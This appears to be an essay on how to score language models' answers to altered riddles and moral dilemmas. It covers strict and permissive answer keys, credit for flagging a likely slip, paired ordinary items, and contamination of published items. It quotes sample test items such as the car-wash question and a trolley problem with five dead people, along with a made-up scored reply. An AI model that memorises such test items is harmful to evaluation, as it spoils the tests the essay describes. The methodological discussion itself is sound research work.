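*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* scored each reply to the car-wash question on whether it recommended driving and whether it mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. With one of the long prompts, six of 20 replies recommended driving and seven mentioned the requirement, but only two did both. Four replies were right without giving the reason, and five gave the reason but didn't recommend driving. A test that recorded only the final answers would have missed this mismatch. The program that scored the replies searched for set phrases, so it may have misclassified a few.

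Some questions have no single right answer to score against. In the familiar version of one paradox in the Misguided Attention collection, a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a weekday next week and that the day will be a surprise. The prisoner reasons that this is impossible, and is then surprised. In the altered version, the prisoner will not know the day until the executioner tells him on Monday. He concludes that he will never be hanged by surprise, and the execution takes place on Friday. The question is whether it was a surprise.

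If the executioner told the prisoner on Monday that the hanging would be on Friday, the prisoner had four days' notice, so the hanging itself was no surprise. But Monday's news may well have surprised him, since he had convinced himself not to expect a hanging. cpldcpu concedes that there is "still some room for interpretation in this question" and reports that all the models gave confusing answers. It would be unfair to count those answers as failures to read the question.

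Another item in the collection has a similar fault that isn't mentioned in its notes. It repeats the Linda problem but adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The model must then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in that movement. If the description is true, the two are equally likely, so neither option is correct.

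### Strict and permissive keys

One way to score an unclear question is to accept more than one answer. *The Riddle Riddle* had a preregistered plan, recorded before data collection, to accept one answer per riddle. The researchers assumed that genuine riddles had only inventive answers and altered ones only literal answers, but they found exceptions while marking the replies. If three girls share an umbrella and stay dry, the expected answer is that it isn't raining, but a very big umbrella would also explain it.

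They therefore switched their main measure to a permissive key, which accepted other answers that logically solved the problem. Changing a measure after seeing the data is risky, because researchers can choose whichever version suits them. But they also published the results under the original strict key, and models still did better on the genuine riddles and people on the altered ones.

The key still affected individual figures, so quoting one without naming the key leaves out important information. People got 36.7% of the genuine riddles right under the strict key and 50.5% under the permissive one, but their score on the altered riddles rose only from 77.4% to 80.5%. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank from about 41 percentage points to 30.

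A permissive key can also hide cases where a model answers the familiar riddle instead of the altered one. For the altered cowboy riddle, such a key accepts the answer that the horse is called Sunday because the story allows a horse with that name, but this is also the answer to the familiar riddle. Anyone who uses a permissive key should therefore also record whether each reply used a trick, as these researchers did.

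A flag earns no credit under either key. Under both, the model that graded the replies had to give zero to any reply with more than one answer and label it ambiguous, and the researchers left ambiguous replies out of their analysis. That was reasonable for their purposes, since they had asked for "one definitive answer", but it means the study had no way to credit the reply that was least trouble for the user in the 30% example.

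### Changes that would make the scores more informative

Comparing models with people on the same items is a good start. Opper, the company behind the trolley debate with the broken lever, also asked 10,000 people the car-wash question. According to Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% chose "drive". A model that says "walk" therefore gives the same answer as more than a quarter of them. But people could only choose "drive" or "walk", so we can't tell who overlooked the car, who assumed it was already at the car wash and who was joking.

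It would help to ask people what they think the writer of an altered dilemma meant, as well as how they would answer it. Srikanth and colleagues did something similar when they had two people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each interpretation was to match the asker's need. Their scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.57, so a test maker would need more than two raters. If most readers who know the trolley problem take "dead" as deliberate and "van" as a typo, the test could score the two prompts differently. These readers' ratings would still only estimate what users meant, and someone would have to ask real users to check them.

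Context can settle the user's purpose more directly. The tests described earlier included a note that the wording was correct, but a test could also include context that suggests a slip. For the same dilemma, one user might say that they teach an ethics class and have typed a standard problem from memory, while another might say that they have changed a famous problem to see whether their students read carefully. A charitable reader should at least mention the possible slip to the first user and simply answer the second. Like the note about the wording, either message would draw attention to the change, so the results would overstate how well models do without such context.

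Some tests restrict the possible answers instead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their more open-ended puzzle variations, for example by turning an open question into a choice between three plausible answers. This makes marking easier, but it prevents a model from pointing out a possible mistake in the question, and the options may reveal that the familiar answer is wrong.

To give credit for flagging, a rubric must distinguish flagged corrections from silent ones, and some existing rubrics don't. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests whether models correct false statements about images, gives the same "correction" label to replies that point out the error and replies that just use the right fact. This is defensible when the image shows who is right. In an altered dilemma, however, it would give full credit to a model that silently replaced "dead" with "living", as though the user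 had made a factual error.

*RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations, comes closer to what is needed for altered dilemmas. It records whether a reply detects a faulty premise and separately scores from 0 to 2 how well the reply handles it. This distinguishes a model that detects the problem but handles it badly from one that misses it.

Each altered dilemma should come with its ordinary version to guard against needless flags. In the ordinary version, a model would lose points for asking whether the five people are really alive, much as Wang and colleagues penalized unnecessary corrections. Pairing is harder for moral dilemmas than for puzzles because the ordinary trolley problem has no agreed answer. A test can't require the verdict to change, since someone who would never pull the lever is right not to pull it in the altered version either. But it can check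 whether the reasons change, especially whether the model still counts the five as lives to save in the altered version.

That check would also let researchers report substitution separately from other errors, as *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* does for puzzles. But it is hard to automate reliably. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had a model check final answers, it agreed with human markers about 96% of the time. When they had one classify the errors in each step of the reasoning, agreement fell to 71%. Automatic marking is therefore much better at detecting wrong answers than at identifying why they are wrong. For a small set of dilemmas, people rather than a model should probably read the replies.

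### Trick questions that models may have seen

All of these measures become less useful once the questions are in the training data. The Misguided Attention prompts have a license that lets anyone copy them, and by May 2025 other users had copied the whole project 21 times on GitHub. Some of the prompts also have notes beside them that rule out the familiar answer. For example, the note after a riddle about something that is tall when young and taller when old is "Definitely not a candle". *The Riddle Riddle* prints all 30 of its altered riddles with both answer keys.

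To check whether a model has memorized an altered dilemma, researchers could adapt the memorization test from the riddle study. They could give the model the words "Imagine a runaway trolley is hurtling down a track towards five" and ask it to continue the text exactly. If it wrote "dead people", it would almost certainly have seen the altered version. If it wrote something else, it might still have seen the altered version, because the ordinary version is much more common and the model may continue with that instead.

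Fresh questions are safer, which is why Kilov and colleagues used unpublished scenarios in their second experiment. But readers can't check questions that are kept secret. They can find the wrong answer keys in ReasoningTrap only because it prints some of the problems. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a sample of the questions and the method for writing them, keep the rest private until the results are out, and write new ones for the next round of models.

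### One answer under three rubrics

Suppose a model is given the trolley problem with five dead people on the track and replies, "'Dead' may be a slip. If you mean the usual problem, I would pull the lever, because one death is better than five. If the five are already dead, I would leave the lever alone, because pulling it would only kill someone."

The table shows how this reply scores under three simple rubrics made up for the purpose. For comparison, it also shows scores for the one-sentence reply "Pull the lever, because one death is better than five."

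| Rubric | What earns credit | Reply that mentions the slip | Reply that only says to pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict key | "Leave the lever alone", with no second answer | 0 out of 1 | 0 out of 1 |
| Permissive key | The right verdict for either version | 1 out of 1 | 1 out of 1 |
| Separate scores | Noticing "dead" (1 point), handling it well (up to 2), and the right verdict for the question as written (1) | 3 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |

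The strict key fails both replies and the permissive key passes both, so only the separate scores distinguish the reply that gives the user what they need on either reading from the one that might get somebody killed. The first reply loses a point for handling because it puts the less likely reading first. A marker could reasonably disagree with that deduction, but the rubric makes the disagreement visible.

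The second reply gets 0 out of 4 whether the model suspected a mistake without saying so or missed the word "dead". This score is fair as a judgment of the reply, because the user receives the same sentence either way.
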